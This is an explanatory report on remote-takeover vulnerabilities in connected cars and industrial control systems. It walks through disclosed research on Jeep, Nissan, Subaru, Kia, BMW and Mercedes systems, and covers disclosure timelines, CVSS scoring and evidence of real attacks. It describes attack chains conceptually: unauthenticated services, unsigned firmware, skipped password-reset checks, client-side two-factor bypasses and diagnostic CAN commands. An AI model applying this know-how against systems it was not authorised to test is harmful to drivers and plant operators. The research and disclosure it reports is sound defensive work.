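# Security vulnerabilities of deployed autonomous systems and the risk of remote takeover

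## How a connected machine can be commanded from outside

A connected machine accepts commands over a network as well as from someone standing next to it. Many new cars work this way, as do the controllers that run waterworks and chemical plants, many robots, and AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by using tools and accounts on someone's behalf). This lets an owner warm a car from the kitchen, or a manufacturer repair the software in a million vehicles without seeing any of them. But the machine needs a way to verify who sent each command. If that fails, the result can be a remote takeover, in which someone gains the power to command the machine from a distance without permission.

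Intruders often use the same channel as the owner, so it helps to see first how an ordinary order travels.

### Unlocking a car by phone

*Security Research Report on Mercedes-Benz Cars* (2020), by the car security team Sky-Go, traces an unlock request for an E-Class from the phone to the door and back.

When the owner taps "unlock" in the app, the app sends a request over the internet to the back end, which is the set of servers, databases and staff websites the manufacturer uses to manage its cars. The back end has to check who sent the request and whether that person is authorized to use that car. Every later step depends on those checks being correct.

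The back end then sends a text message to the telematics unit, which connects the vehicle to the mobile network and the back end. The back end encrypts the contents with a key it shares with the unit and adds a digest, a short string computed from the message that stops matching if anyone alters the message. The unit requests a new key each time it starts up.

The unit decrypts the message and checks the digest. A correct digest shows that the sender held the key, which should mean that the sender is the back end. It can't show that the owner asked for anything, so the car relies completely on the back end for that.

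Next the telematics unit puts an instruction on the CAN bus, the shared wiring over which a vehicle's control computers exchange messages. By default, these computers don't check who sent a message. In *A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Valasek and Miller (2014) put their number at 20 to 100 per car, including one for the anti-lock brakes and another for tightening the seatbelts. The computer that controls the lock receives a message in the right format and moves the lock. The telematics unit then receives the result and sends it to the back end.

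Some manufacturers split the wiring into several buses and put a gateway computer between them. Keen Security Lab's *0 Days And Mitigations* (2019) shows a BMW layout in which the doors, windows and wipers share a body bus behind a central gateway. A gateway can keep a compromised radio from reaching the brakes, but it doesn't help the door computer distinguish an owner's unlock command from a stranger's.

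Sky-Go judged the link between Mercedes's back-end servers and its cars to be well protected, better than at most manufacturers, and looked for flaws in the servers instead. The servers did not authenticate requests from the app, SecurityWeek reported, and the researchers said they could control any connected Mercedes in China, which they estimated at over 2 million cars. The encryption between the servers and the cars still worked, but it would not have stopped an intruder, because the servers would have sent the intruder's commands over the same encrypted link.

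*Beemer, Open Thyself!*, by Spaar and Scherschel, describes a flaw in BMW's remote unlocking system. A text message woke the car, which took about a minute to start the relevant systems and then fetched the unlock order from BMW's server. The car checked that the order contained its own vehicle identification number (VIN). But BMW had put the same secret keys in every car, and the car fetched the order over an unencrypted connection without checking that the server was BMW's. Anyone able to pose as the mobile network could therefore also pose as BMW. The flaw affected 2.2 million cars.

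Tesla has tried to remove its back end from the chain of trust. According to Tesla's *Developer's Guide to Virtual Keys*, a car carries out an outside application's command only if the command bears a digital signature that matches a key already stored in the car, and a user with access to the car has to add that key. Even Tesla's own back end cannot use these command functions, according to the guide. However, Tesla can add keys remotely to cars sold through its business programme, and according to Tesla's *Vehicle Commands*, most business vehicles and older Model S and X cars are exempt from the signing software. This account of the design is Tesla's own, and no outside test supports it. The signing key sits on the application's server, so an intruder there could presumably sign commands for every car that accepts the key.

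### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication means checking who someone is, using a credential (a password, key, certificate or token). Authorisation means checking what that person may do.

A server can correctly authenticate a customer and still let them unlock a neighbour's car if it doesn't check which vehicles belong to the customer's account. *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* reported that Curry and his colleagues could lock, unlock and start cars from Kia, Honda, Infiniti, Nissan and Acura using only the VIN. In some countries the VIN must be legible through the windscreen, and knowing it doesn't prove that someone is authorised to control the car. Manufacturers can also restrict access by function. Tesla, for example, has one permission for applications that read a car's location and another for those that unlock it or start it remotely.

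Authentication can also fail while appearing to work. The *Review of the Security of Backward-Compatible Automotive Inter-ECU Communication* (2019) describes a telematics unit that gave callers a "random" challenge that was the same every time the unit started, so an attacker could easily pass it. Sky-Go found certificates for three world regions in the Mercedes unit of a car from the Chinese market. Mercedes had issued the certificates so that a car could identify itself, but they also gave access to some of the back-end servers that support the whole fleet.

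A badly configured unit in a single car gives an intruder access to that car only. The manufacturer's back end can send messages to every car it has connected, so an intruder who can give the back end orders can reach all of those cars from any distance.

The BMW fault lies somewhere in between, because all 2.2 million cars shared the same keys but an attacker needed radio equipment near each target, within a hundred metres or slightly more in a city. The fault was a serious problem for the owner of a parked car, but it would have been hard to use to unlock all of a country's BMWs at once.

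Central control makes repair easier. Sky-Go's *Security Research on Mercedes-Benz* (2020), the slides accompanying the report, shows that the affected services were shut down on 23 August 2019, an initial fix followed three days later, and all the access flaws were fixed by 12 September. BMW sent its fix to the cars over the mobile network, so a car in an underground garage could miss it.

### The same journey in an industrial plant

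Engineers call the computers that run physical processes operational technology. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term as systems that detect or directly cause change by monitoring and controlling devices and processes. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) covers how to secure these systems.

When an operator uses a screen to close a valve, the screen's software sends a message over the plant network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors or switches. The controller changes the signal on one of its outputs, and the valve moves. The operator may need a password to use the screen, but the controller often accepts commands without one, and the valve responds to whatever signal it receives.

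Many operators still use old industrial protocols that lack basic authentication, so an intruder on the network can impersonate a device or alter a message in transit. MeriTalk reported guidance on this problem from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in February 2026. Secure versions have existed for over two decades, but Joe Saunders, who runs a security company, says in Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* that they do little good while they remain "too costly, complex, or fragile" for operators to adopt widely. Plants also have different priorities from offices. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026) ranks keeping the process running above keeping its data secret.

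The plant network itself is therefore the main barrier. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists the usual ways to get past it, including insecure remote access points and poor separation between the office network and the plant.

The last line of defence is a safety controller, a separate industrial controller that shuts a process down when readings become dangerous. If the pressure in a tank passes a limit, the safety controller closes the feed, whatever the operator's screen shows or the ordinary controller is doing. This protection depends on the two controllers being independent, so an intruder who can reprogram both can push the process past its safe limits without triggering a shutdown.

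Plants usually have no equivalent of the car maker's back end, a single set of servers that can command every vehicle. But many plants buy the same products, so the same weaknesses appear at many sites. CISA and its partners warned in January 2025 that industrial products commonly ship with weak authentication and insecure default passwords, which attackers can exploit "across multiple victims".

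### Five levels of control

The level of control an intruder gained shows how far they got, from reading a machine's location to stopping its brakes from working. News reports tend to call the machine "hacked" in either case.

| Level of control | What the intruder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | See or hear what the machine records | Listening to a conversation in a car through its telematics unit, a possibility that Valasek and Miller describe |
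| Sending ordinary commands | Do what the owner's app can do | Unlocking a Mercedes and starting its engine, as Sky-Go did |
| Changing software | Run new code on the machine | Code that Keen Security Lab placed on BMW's telematics unit |
| Controlling motion or a physical process | Brake, steer, open a valve | University researchers' route through a car's gateway to the braking computer, which Valasek and Miller recount |
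| Disabling the safety functions | Remove the protection against dangerous states | The Triton attack on a plant's safety controllers in 2017 |

An intruder who can run code on one of a car's computers still has to do more to control the wheels. Valasek and Miller divide an attack on a car's physical functions into stages. The intruder gets into a computer with a radio link, then passes messages, often through a gateway, to the computers that control steering or braking, and finally works out which messages produce which action. Those messages differ between manufacturers and sometimes between model years. Some computers also ignore certain messages while the car is moving.

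Driver assistance features make it easier for an attacker with access to a car's internal network to control the car physically. The collision prevention system in the Toyota Prius that Valasek and Miller had studied would brake on receiving certain CAN messages, so an attacker who could send messages on the bus could stop the car without exploiting another flaw. They concluded that cars with more computer-controlled features were likely to be more susceptible, though they called this an assumption.

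In a plant the gap can vanish altogether. Closing a valve is an ordinary command, and it is also control of a physical process.

A Tesla case from 2021 shows why the levels need to be kept distinct. Two researchers found a way to compromise parked cars over Wi-Fi. Schneier (2021), in *Tesla Remotely Hacked from a Drone*, relayed that an attacker could unlock the doors and trunk, move the seats, and change the steering and acceleration modes. The attack gave no control over driving the car, although these actions sound close to it. An attacker could do roughly what a driver can do by pressing buttons on the console.

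### Flaws, demonstrations and attacks

A vulnerability is a fault that somebody could exploit. In a demonstration, researchers exploit the fault to prove that it can be done, normally on machines they own or have permission to test. In a malicious attack, somebody exploits it on another person's machine without permission.

In the BMW case, 2.2 million cars had the vulnerability. Spaar demonstrated it on several cars supplied by ADAC, the German motorists' club. BMW Group said that no attacks had come to light. Spaar and Scherschel noted that unlocking a car this way left no traces, so attacks could have gone unnoticed, but the lack of traces is not evidence that any occurred.

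Larger collections of vulnerabilities can also be mistaken for records of criminal attacks. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes the same general chain of app, cloud platform, telematics unit and CAN bus, and collects 649 exploitable vulnerabilities. The exploits worked on real vehicles, but 592 of the vulnerabilities came from competitions in which the manufacturers had authorised the use of the cars.

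A combined count of all three would mostly reflect how many people were looking. If more teams examine cars, the number of known vulnerabilities rises, even if every car is safer than last year's. Attacks, by contrast, are undercounted because they enter the record only if a victim notices and reports them.

### CVE numbers and severity scores

A disclosed vulnerability may receive a CVE number, a public identifier that lets the maker, its customers and researchers confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Tencent Security Keen Lab's *Experimental Security Assessment of Mercedes-Benz Cars* (2021) was a case of coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report flaws privately before publishing them. The maker's security team requested CVE numbers on 21 January 2021 and began rolling out new fixes on 30 January, and the public report followed in May. Not every flaw gets a number. Sky-Go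 had found 19 flaws in its own Mercedes research, and SecurityWeek mentioned CVE numbers only for some of those in the telematics unit.

Many of these entries also carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), with 9.0 and above counting as critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score rates the flaw's innate characteristics, regardless of where the product is installed. As of June 2024, the NVD also gave a flaw a 10.0 if the maker had published no details about it, so a 10.0 does not always mean the flaw is severe.

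The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) accounts poorly for physical danger. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) noted criticism that the previous version failed to represent human safety and industrial control systems adequately. Version 4.0 added a safety metric, which CERT/CC's *Safety* defines as the potential for harm to humans or the environment. But it is a supplemental metric, and FIRST, which owns CVSS, says in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that supplemental metrics do not change the final score. SecurityWeek reported that safety values were also added to the environmental metrics, which do affect the score. A plant operator can use those to rescore a flaw for its own site, but the published base score stays the same, so a flaw that lets a stranger open a valve can have the same base score as one that exposes a customer database.

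## The Jeep Cherokee of 2015 and the Nissan Leaf of 2025

In July 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek interfered with an unmodified Jeep Cherokee over a mobile connection, from miles away, while a journalist drove it along a highway. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes the attack. Ten years later the security company PCAutomotive presented a similar attack on a Nissan Leaf. Both cars had an entertainment unit connected to the outside world and to the CAN bus.

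### The objection about physical access

In 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed that someone who could send messages on a car's CAN bus could stop its engine and affect its brakes. Critics replied that an attacker would need physical access to the car, and could then simply cut a cable instead.

The same groups answered the objection in 2011 by breaking into a car remotely through the radio's music player software, the Bluetooth connection and the telematics unit. But they didn't name the car or document the attacks in detail. The objection came up again when Miller and Valasek jerked the wheel of a Toyota Prius and disabled the brakes of a Ford Escape, because they had used laptops wired to the cars (WGBH, 2015). Toyota responded that the whole industry focused on stopping attacks from wireless devices outside the vehicle, and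 that it believed its own systems were "robust and secure".

They responded by hacking the Jeep. They chose it after comparing the designs of many cars, because it had a lot of wireless connections, few internal barriers and computers that could steer and brake. It was also within their budget.

### A service left open on the mobile network

The Jeep's entertainment unit was a Uconnect system made by Harman. It handled the radio, navigation, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi hotspot and mobile connection, so it was also the car's telematics unit.

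The unit ran an internal message service that let its programs pass requests to one another. Such a service normally accepts requests from its callers without checking them, since they are all on the same computer. In the Jeep, it also accepted connections from the network and required no credentials. One of its functions would run any system command the caller supplied, so Valasek and Miller could run their own code on the unit without a sophisticated exploit, a step they called "trivial".

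Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek first got into the Jeep through its Wi-Fi hotspot. This attack was rather limited because the hotspot had a range of about 32 metres and worked only if the owner paid $34.99 a month for it. An attacker also needed the password, but the Jeep's head unit had generated theirs so predictably that they could have guessed it almost at once.

Then they found that the service was also listening on the mobile connection. They assumed the carrier, Sprint, would block traffic between two customers' devices, so they bought miniature cell towers, of the kind carriers supply to homes with bad reception, to make the Jeep join their own network. They didn't need the towers, because Sprint let any device on its network connect to any other, anywhere in the country. Valasek reached the Jeep in St. Louis from Pittsburgh. An attacker had to be on Sprint's network, because the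 service was not reachable from the public internet.

The attack therefore depended on a fault in the car and a gap at the carrier. Without the gap, the attacker would have had to be close to the car.

### From the entertainment unit to the CAN bus

An intruder running code on the entertainment unit could track the car, change the radio volume and set the fan speed, but had to send messages on the CAN bus to affect the driving.

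The Jeep had two CAN buses. One linked the brakes, steering, engine and transmission, and the other linked comfort features such as the seats and air conditioning. The entertainment unit was connected to both, and no gateway separated it from the brakes. But its main processor couldn't write to either bus directly. It had to go through a second chip, which would send only a fixed set of messages for it.

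But the main processor could install new software on the second chip, and the chip didn't require a digital signature showing that the software came from the manufacturer. Valasek and Miller modified the chip's software so that it would send any message they liked, and installed it remotely. The installation took about 25 seconds and restarted the unit, which a driver might have noticed. A mistake at this stage would have ruined the unit.

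The second chip separated the internet from the brakes as long as its software was intact. But the designers had made it possible to rewrite that software from the internet-connected side, which an intruder would reach first.

### What they could control, and at what speed

Andy Greenberg of Wired was driving at 70 mph when Miller and Valasek took over his air conditioning, radio and windscreen wipers. Then they cut the transmission, and his accelerator stopped working. Losing power among trucks on a highway was the most dangerous effect they showed at that speed. Schneier (2015), in *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving*, quoted Greenberg's account of rolling down an exit ramp and restoring the transmission by turning the ignition off and on.

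The paper describes a much more limited attack than The Truth About Cars' *Security Flaw in Uconnect Lets Hackers Remotely Kill Jeep's Engine* (2015), which reported that the attack could control "just about any part of the car". The limits come from the two kinds of message on a CAN bus.

A car's computers constantly exchange normal messages. Valasek and Miller could imitate these to operate the turn signals and door locks and make the rev counter show a false reading. Diagnostic messages, which a mechanic's equipment sends during tests, gave them more control. They could kill the engine or start the procedure for bleeding the brakes, during which the brake pedal does nothing. But most of the car's computers ignore diagnostic messages above roughly 5 to 10 mph, so both attacks worked only at low speed. Valasek and Miller noted that an attacker who could fake the speed reading might get around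 this limit, but they did not demonstrate it.

Taking over the steering was harder than in the earlier cars. The Jeep's parking system could turn the wheel in response to normal messages, but it shut down if it received conflicting instructions. Valasek and Miller first had to use a diagnostic message to stop the real parking computer from sending messages, so they could steer only at low speed. According to The Truth About Cars, they could steer only in reverse.

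They also failed to make the Jeep brake by imitating its collision prevention system, a method that had worked on the Prius. The Prius acted on whichever message arrived more often, but the Jeep's brake computer detected that the real and false messages disagreed and switched collision prevention off. The driver lost that safety feature, but the car did not brake suddenly in traffic.

These limits reflect modest effort by two researchers. They had spent a year finding the right messages for the Ford and the Toyota, and they didn't repeat that work for the Jeep because they mainly wanted to prove that someone could access it remotely.

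### Estimating the number of exposed cars

Valasek and Miller searched Sprint's network for cars whose service responded. In one session they found 2,695 vehicles, with 21 duplicates among the results.

Valasek and Miller estimated the total with a method that biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later makes a second catch. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second catch, the larger the estimated population. Valasek and Miller treated the duplicates as the marked fish in the second catch. Their formula was roughly the square of the number of cars seen, divided by the number of duplicates. With small statistical corrections, this became 2,694 × 2,694 ÷ 19, or about 382,000, and they gave a range of 292,000 to 471,000.

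The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2017) from FCA US, Fiat Chrysler's American company. That is three times the top of Valasek and Miller's range. They acknowledged that their figure was low and that their search didn't quite fit the method's assumptions. A search of this kind also finds only cars that are online at the time, which may explain part of the gap. The recall also included the Chrysler 300, the Dodge Charger and the Dodge Challenger, which had not turned up in the search.

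The researchers did not break into the cars they found, and they had worked out the physical controls only for the 2014 Cherokee, so neither number is a count of cars they had shown they could steer or stop. But the open service had a very wide reach. Valasek and Miller pointed out that a compromised car could find and infect others, so a single attack could have spread through the fleet by itself.

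### Disclosure, the carrier's block and the recall

The manufacturer already knew about the open service when the researchers reported it, as FCA US (2015) stated in a chronology for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The table combines dates from that chronology and the researchers' paper.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside firm's security test finds the open connection, and the supplier starts work on improvements |
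| July 2014 | FCA US begins adding a fix to new 2015 models |
| October 2014 | Valasek and Miller tell Fiat Chrysler that the service is exposed and vulnerable |
| March 2015 | They report that they can reprogram the second chip, and say they will present the work in August |
| May 2015 | They report that the service is reachable over the mobile network as well as Wi-Fi |
| 16 July 2015 | FCA US releases an update for cars already sold |
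| 21 July 2015 | Wired publishes its article, and NHTSA asks for a recall |
| 23 July 2015 | Sprint blocks the connection nationwide (Valasek and Miller give 24 July) |
| 24 July 2015 | FCA US announces the recall |

Owners of 2013 and 2014 cars waited 18 months from the first test for a fix, a year longer than buyers of new cars. It isn't clear from the chronology whether the company understood before May 2015 that a stranger could use the open connection from across the country. If the company thought the danger stopped at Wi-Fi range, the delay is easier to understand. The production fix doesn't seem to have been complete, since Valasek and Miller's search still found 2015 models that responded.

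Sprint's block took effect two days after the article, or three according to the researchers, and owners didn't have to do anything. By both the recall report's account and the researchers', an attacker then had to be near the car. According to the recall report, the remaining risk was limited to Wi-Fi range, about 30 metres, and to the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to the hotspot. Valasek and Miller thought an attacker with a miniature cell tower near an unpatched car could still get in.

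The software update was slower because each car needed it separately, from a USB drive or a dealer, though FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report* (2017) eventually listed nearly 1.4 million cars as repaired. In August 2015 the company also recalled 7,810 Jeep Renegades, a model it had not known in mid-July was affected (FCA US, 2015).

The company was defensive in public. FCA US (2015) wrote on its blog on 22 July that it knew of no real-world hack of any of its vehicles, and acknowledged that the researchers had been in contact about some of their work. Levin (2015), in *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack*, found it troubling that the company had known about the work for so long. When FCA US announced the recall in its *Statement* (2015), it wrote "No defect has been found" and described the recall as voluntary.

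The same statement claimed that the hack had required "prolonged physical access to a subject vehicle". That was true of the research, since Miller and Valasek spent months with their own Jeep, but it was misleading about the risk to other owners, because an attacker who had done that work on one car would not have needed physical access to the next. FCA US's *Unhacking the hack* (2015) more carefully applied the claim to cars after Sprint's block. It also credited the company with opening the dialogue with NHTSA. The company did call the regulator on 15 July, but only to say that it planned a service bulletin and customer letters. According to the company's own chronology, NHTSA requested the recall six days later.

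### The Nissan Leaf

*Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf* (Evdokimov and Motspan, 2025) describes PCAutomotive's attack on a Leaf built in 2020. The team assembled a test bench from parts bought on eBay and at a Budapest scrapyard, and bypassed the anti-theft check meant to stop the entertainment unit from working outside its original car.

The researchers broke into the Nissan Leaf through Bluetooth. The software for hands-free calls copied data from a phone into memory without properly checking its length, which let a malicious device run code with full privileges on the entertainment unit. The attacker had to be near the car for this step, and the car accepted a new device only while a particular menu was open. After that, the attacker could be anywhere, because the entertainment unit had internet access through the telematics unit, and the researchers used it to keep a connection to the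 car open. A known weakness in the processor's start-up checks, with a CVE number from 2017, let their changes survive a restart.

The next stage closely resembled the attack on the Jeep. The Leaf's main processor could not write freely to the CAN bus, and a second chip sent only approved types of message on its behalf. But this chip verified a digital signature on new software, both when it received the software and when it started up, so the method used on the Jeep would have failed. PCAutomotive had to find a separate memory fault in how the chip handled requests from the main processor, which it used to send messages of its choice.

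The Leaf also had a gateway, which the Jeep lacked. It filtered traffic from the entertainment unit to the other buses, but it let through a broad range of messages, including the diagnostic commands the researchers wanted. They had learned those commands by buying Nissan's workshop equipment and recording what it sent.

With these commands they could fold the mirrors, unlock the doors, sound the horn, operate the wipers and lights, and turn the steering wheel. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reported that these functions worked while the car was moving, but gave no speed. An intruder could also track the car and record conversations inside it. The commands that Evdokimov and Motspan listed did not include braking or acceleration.

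The Leaf was harder to attack than the Jeep because it had signed software and a gateway, but the researchers still reached the steering. The larger difference is in how an attacker could get access. Anyone on Sprint's network could contact hundreds of thousands of Fiat Chrysler cars, whereas an attacker had to get near each Leaf once before controlling it remotely.

PCAutomotive sent its findings to Nissan on 2 August 2023. Until December, the two sides discussed how serious the findings were. In January 2024 the researchers sent a video of the whole attack, and three weeks later Nissan confirmed the vulnerabilities, said it was planning mitigations and accepted the plan to publish.

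Getting CVE numbers took much longer. Nissan told the researchers to request the numbers themselves. MITRE, which administers the CVE system, referred them to Bosch, and Bosch replied in September 2024 that Nissan had told it nothing about the vulnerabilities. In March 2025, more than 19 months after the first report, Bosch declined to register the vulnerabilities and referred the researchers to the automotive security group ASRG. The vulnerabilities eventually received eight CVE numbers.

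Nissan told SecurityWeek that it would not disclose specific countermeasures, for security reasons, and that it would keep developing technology against cyberattacks. Owners can't tell from this statement whether Nissan has repaired their cars. Fiat Chrysler had denied that there was a defect, but it published a list of affected models and a way to get the update.

### Tesla's mobile connection

Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan (2025), in *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars*, examined cellular connections, the kind of link that had exposed the Jeep, in a Tesla Model 3 and a Cybertruck. They put each car in a tent that blocked radio signals and ran their own 4G network inside it. They assumed an attacker who could listen to radio traffic or operate a false cell tower near the car, but had no access to Tesla's servers or the vehicle's software.

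They found that such an attacker could identify a car by its subscriber number, draw it away from its real carrier, and send it text messages and false emergency broadcasts without the driver's knowledge. Phones have some of the same weaknesses, but their owners can switch networks or turn on airplane mode. A car chooses its tower itself, often favouring the strongest signal, and the driver sees little of what it is doing.

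These attacks could expose a car's location or cut off its services, including software updates. They gave no control over the car, whereas anyone who connected to the Jeep could immediately run commands on it. The difference suggests progress, but it doesn't show that Tesla's telematics unit is free of software flaws that would let an attacker run code. Bitsikas and colleagues deliberately tested how the cars behaved on a hostile network and did not look for such flaws.

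The car still cannot reliably verify that the network it joins is genuine, so its security depends heavily on what it accepts over that network. A false network was enough to unlock the BMWs described earlier. If Tesla's signed commands work as the company describes, a false network could block an unlock command but could not forge one.

Tesla responded that some of the problems might lie with its suppliers, including Quectel, which makes the modem, and the chip company Qualcomm. Both suppliers acknowledged the findings and said they would investigate. Other manufacturers use similar parts, so the weaknesses may extend beyond Tesla, though the researchers tested only Tesla's cars.

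### Whether anyone has done this maliciously

All three studies were demonstrations. In the Jeep case, NHTSA also looked for real attacks. It received the researchers' report on 20 July 2015 and opened an inquiry four days later (NHTSA, 2015). When it closed the inquiry on 5 January 2016, it had found no confirmed hacking (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2016).

Investigators reviewed 30 reports from owners who suspected that hackers had stolen from their car or made it misbehave. Owners submitted 26 of these after the Wired article appeared, which suggests that the publicity led people to reinterpret ordinary faults. Most complaints concerned features such as the radio, navigation or air conditioning. Three owners reported that their engine had stalled and one reported sudden acceleration, but nobody described the steering and braking effects that the researchers had demonstrated.

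NHTSA's finding is fairly good evidence that no wave of attacks took place, but weaker evidence against a single careful attack. A driver whose engine stalls has little reason to suspect a hacker. Valasek and Miller had also noticed possible faults in the Jeep's second chip that might have let an intruder use it without leaving traces, though they never confirmed these faults. The finding also covers only one manufacturer's cars up to January 2016, so it can't rule out a malicious takeover of another make, or a later attack.

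## Car fleets exposed through the manufacturer's web systems

The researchers who attacked the Jeep and the Leaf had to defeat software inside the car. An intruder who gets into the manufacturer's back end can skip most of that work, because the cars already accept commands from it. In November 2024 two researchers entered Subaru's back end through a staff website and could then unlock and start Subarus in the United States, Canada and Japan.

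### Subaru's staff portal

Sam Curry, a security researcher, bought his mother a 2023 Subaru Impreza on the condition that he could borrow it and try to hack it. In *Hacking Subaru*, he describes starting with MySubaru, the app owners use to unlock and start their cars. He found no way to command a car without permission. The app had few functions to attack, and its authorisation checks worked well.

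Curry knew from earlier work on other carmakers that staff websites can sometimes be reached from the public internet and can do more than the customer app. His friend Shubham Shah helped him look for one, and they found the administration portal for Starlink, the Subaru system that provides the cars' remote functions.

Subaru's portal required a staff password, but anyone who knew a valid staff email address could set a new one. Websites normally email a one-time link to confirm that the person resetting a password controls the account's email address. The portal's reset function skipped this step. The site also revealed whether an address belonged to an account, so the researchers could test guesses until they found a valid one.

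The login page requested a second proof of identity after the password. The browser displayed this request, but the server returned data whether or not the user had answered it. Visitors control their own browsers, so they can remove a check that runs only there. Curry wrote that neither technique would be new to people who work in security.

An intruder could then find a customer's car from a surname and ZIP code, an email address, a phone number or a licence plate, and could start, stop, lock, unlock and locate it. They could also read the customer's home address, emergency contacts, vehicle PIN and the last four digits of a payment card. Curry doesn't claim that he could steer or brake a Subaru, or that the stop command would work on a moving one.

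The portal also held a year of location history for each car, accurate to within 5 metres and updated each time the engine started. Curry exported about 1,600 positions for his mother's Impreza. He hadn't realised that Subaru collected this data, though the family had apparently agreed to it when they bought the car.

To check whether some hidden safeguard would stop a complete takeover, the researchers asked a friend for permission to hack her car. She sent them her licence plate number. They used the portal to add themselves as authorised users, waited a few minutes and unlocked the car. She received no notification about the new user or the unlocking.

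Although the customer app was secure, it could not have protected her, because its checks depend on Subaru's list of who may use each car, and the researchers had added themselves to that list.

Curry reported the flaw at 11:54 pm on 20 November. Subaru replied at 7:40 the next morning and fixed it by 4 pm. The flaw was on Subaru's servers, so owners didn't have to install anything. Curry writes that nobody exploited it maliciously, but he doesn't explain how he knows. An intruder using an employee's account could look much like the employee in Subaru's logs.

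### What the fix left in place

The fix stopped strangers from taking over staff accounts. Nothing in Curry's account suggests that it changed what those accounts can do.

He gives the example of an 18-year-old employee in Texas who can look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off any alarm, because such searches are part of the job. He writes that the arrangement "relies on trust" and doubts that anyone can really secure a system that grants such broad access by default.

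Carmakers have reasons to give support staff broad access, since a driver may call for help from anywhere and the person who answers has to be able to find the car. But if every support account can reach every customer, an intruder needs only one account. They could get it by tricking an employee into revealing a password, paying an employee to cooperate or finding a fault in the login page. An employee could also use their own account to follow a former partner.

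Subaru could limit the damage without taking the portal away from its staff. For example, it could let employees open a customer's record only while that customer has a request pending. It could also alert owners when someone gains access to their car, which would have given Curry's friend a few minutes' warning before the doors unlocked.

### Kia's dealer accounts

Five months before the Subaru research, Curry and his colleagues found a similar weakness at Kia that let them send commands to a car using only its licence plate. In an earlier round of research, they could do this using only the VIN.

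Curry's *Hacking Kia* dates the discovery to 11 June 2024. The attack took about 30 seconds and worked on any Kia with the necessary hardware, even if the owner had no active subscription to Kia's connected service. Malwarebytes' *Millions of Kia vehicles were vulnerable to remote attacks* (2024) reports that the affected cars were those built after 2013.

The weakness was in a portal that dealers use to link a new car to its buyer's account. According to CyberInsider, an outsider could register as a dealer. Kaspersky's *How millions of Kia cars could be tracked* notes that any registered dealer could use the portal's powers over a car, not just the one that had sold it.

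Kia had therefore failed at both authentication and authorisation. Verifying that new dealers were genuine would have kept strangers out, but any real dealer could still have taken control of every Kia. Limiting dealers to the cars they had sold would have made a fake dealer account almost useless, since a fake dealer has sold no cars.

An intruder could use these powers to demote the owner and become the car's main user. The intruder could then locate the car, lock or unlock it, and start or stop the engine. As with Subaru, the owner received no alert. CyberInsider reported that the researchers built a tool to demonstrate the attack but never released it.

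Kia needed about two months to fix the problem, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Get Keys to Any Kia With Just A License Plate*. Subaru needed 16 hours. Kia's fix may have taken longer partly because changing what every dealer is allowed to do is presumably harder than repairing a password reset.

### From a contractor's wiki to the gearbox

The researchers got in through websites that Subaru and Kia ran themselves. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) describes a remote audit of an unnamed carmaker that began at one of the carmaker's contractors.

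The contractor had left a wiki open to the internet. A previously unknown flaw in it let the auditors extract a list of users and their scrambled passwords, some of which were weak enough to guess. The auditors used the guessed passwords to log in to the contractor's task tracker, where staff had stored details of the carmaker's telematics servers, including a file of scrambled passwords for one server.

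The carmaker had also misconfigured a firewall, which exposed internal servers. The auditors used a password they had already obtained to read the files on one server, where they found another contractor's credentials. Those credentials gave them full control of the telematics system.

At Subaru and Kia, the researchers could send the commands available to an owner. Kaspersky's auditors could also change the cars' software. They used the telematics system's update command to upload modified software to the telematics unit, which gave them access to the CAN bus and then to the engine and transmission. Kaspersky says an attacker could force a gear change or switch off the engine while someone was driving.

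The fault seems to be that the telematics unit accepted altered software. Kaspersky advised the carmaker to make sure the units verify that commands are authentic, which suggests they did not. The update command itself was not a fault, because carmakers need a way to send over-the-air updates.

Kaspersky sells security products, and its announcement leaves out much of what an outsider would need to judge the claim. Kaspersky doesn't name the carmaker or say how many cars are affected, whether the carmaker has fixed the flaws, or whether the auditors changed gear in a moving car or only concluded that they could.

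The account of reaching the telematics servers is fairly believable because it involves ordinary failures such as weak passwords and stored credentials. The claim about cars in motion calls for more caution because most of the Jeep's computers ignored diagnostic commands above a low speed.

### Volkswagen's location records

A carmaker can also expose a large amount of data without giving anyone control of its cars. In 2024 Cariad, Volkswagen's software subsidiary, left records from about 800,000 electric cars in Europe accessible to outsiders. Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks* attributed the exposure to a misconfiguration in two of Cariad's applications.

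The news magazine Spiegel investigated with the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, after a tip from a whistleblower. Heise's *Stored in the cloud* reports that the records amounted to terabytes of movement data in Amazon's cloud storage, and that in Spiegel's view even "bored teenagers" could have reached them without much difficulty.

The location data were precise for 460,000 of the cars. Nadja Weippert, mayor of Tostedt, found that her Volkswagen's position was recorded every time she switched it off (TechRadar, *Over 800,000 electric car owners and drivers may have had private info*). Spiegel and the hackers traced the journeys of two politicians to verify the leak (Lilli, 2024, *Oops*).

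Cariad said that it collected the data to improve charging and software, and that all of it was pseudonymised, meaning a code replaced the owner's name. But Dataconomy reported that much of the data could be linked to owners' names, addresses and phone numbers. Even without those details, location data can identify an owner by showing which house the car is parked outside every night.

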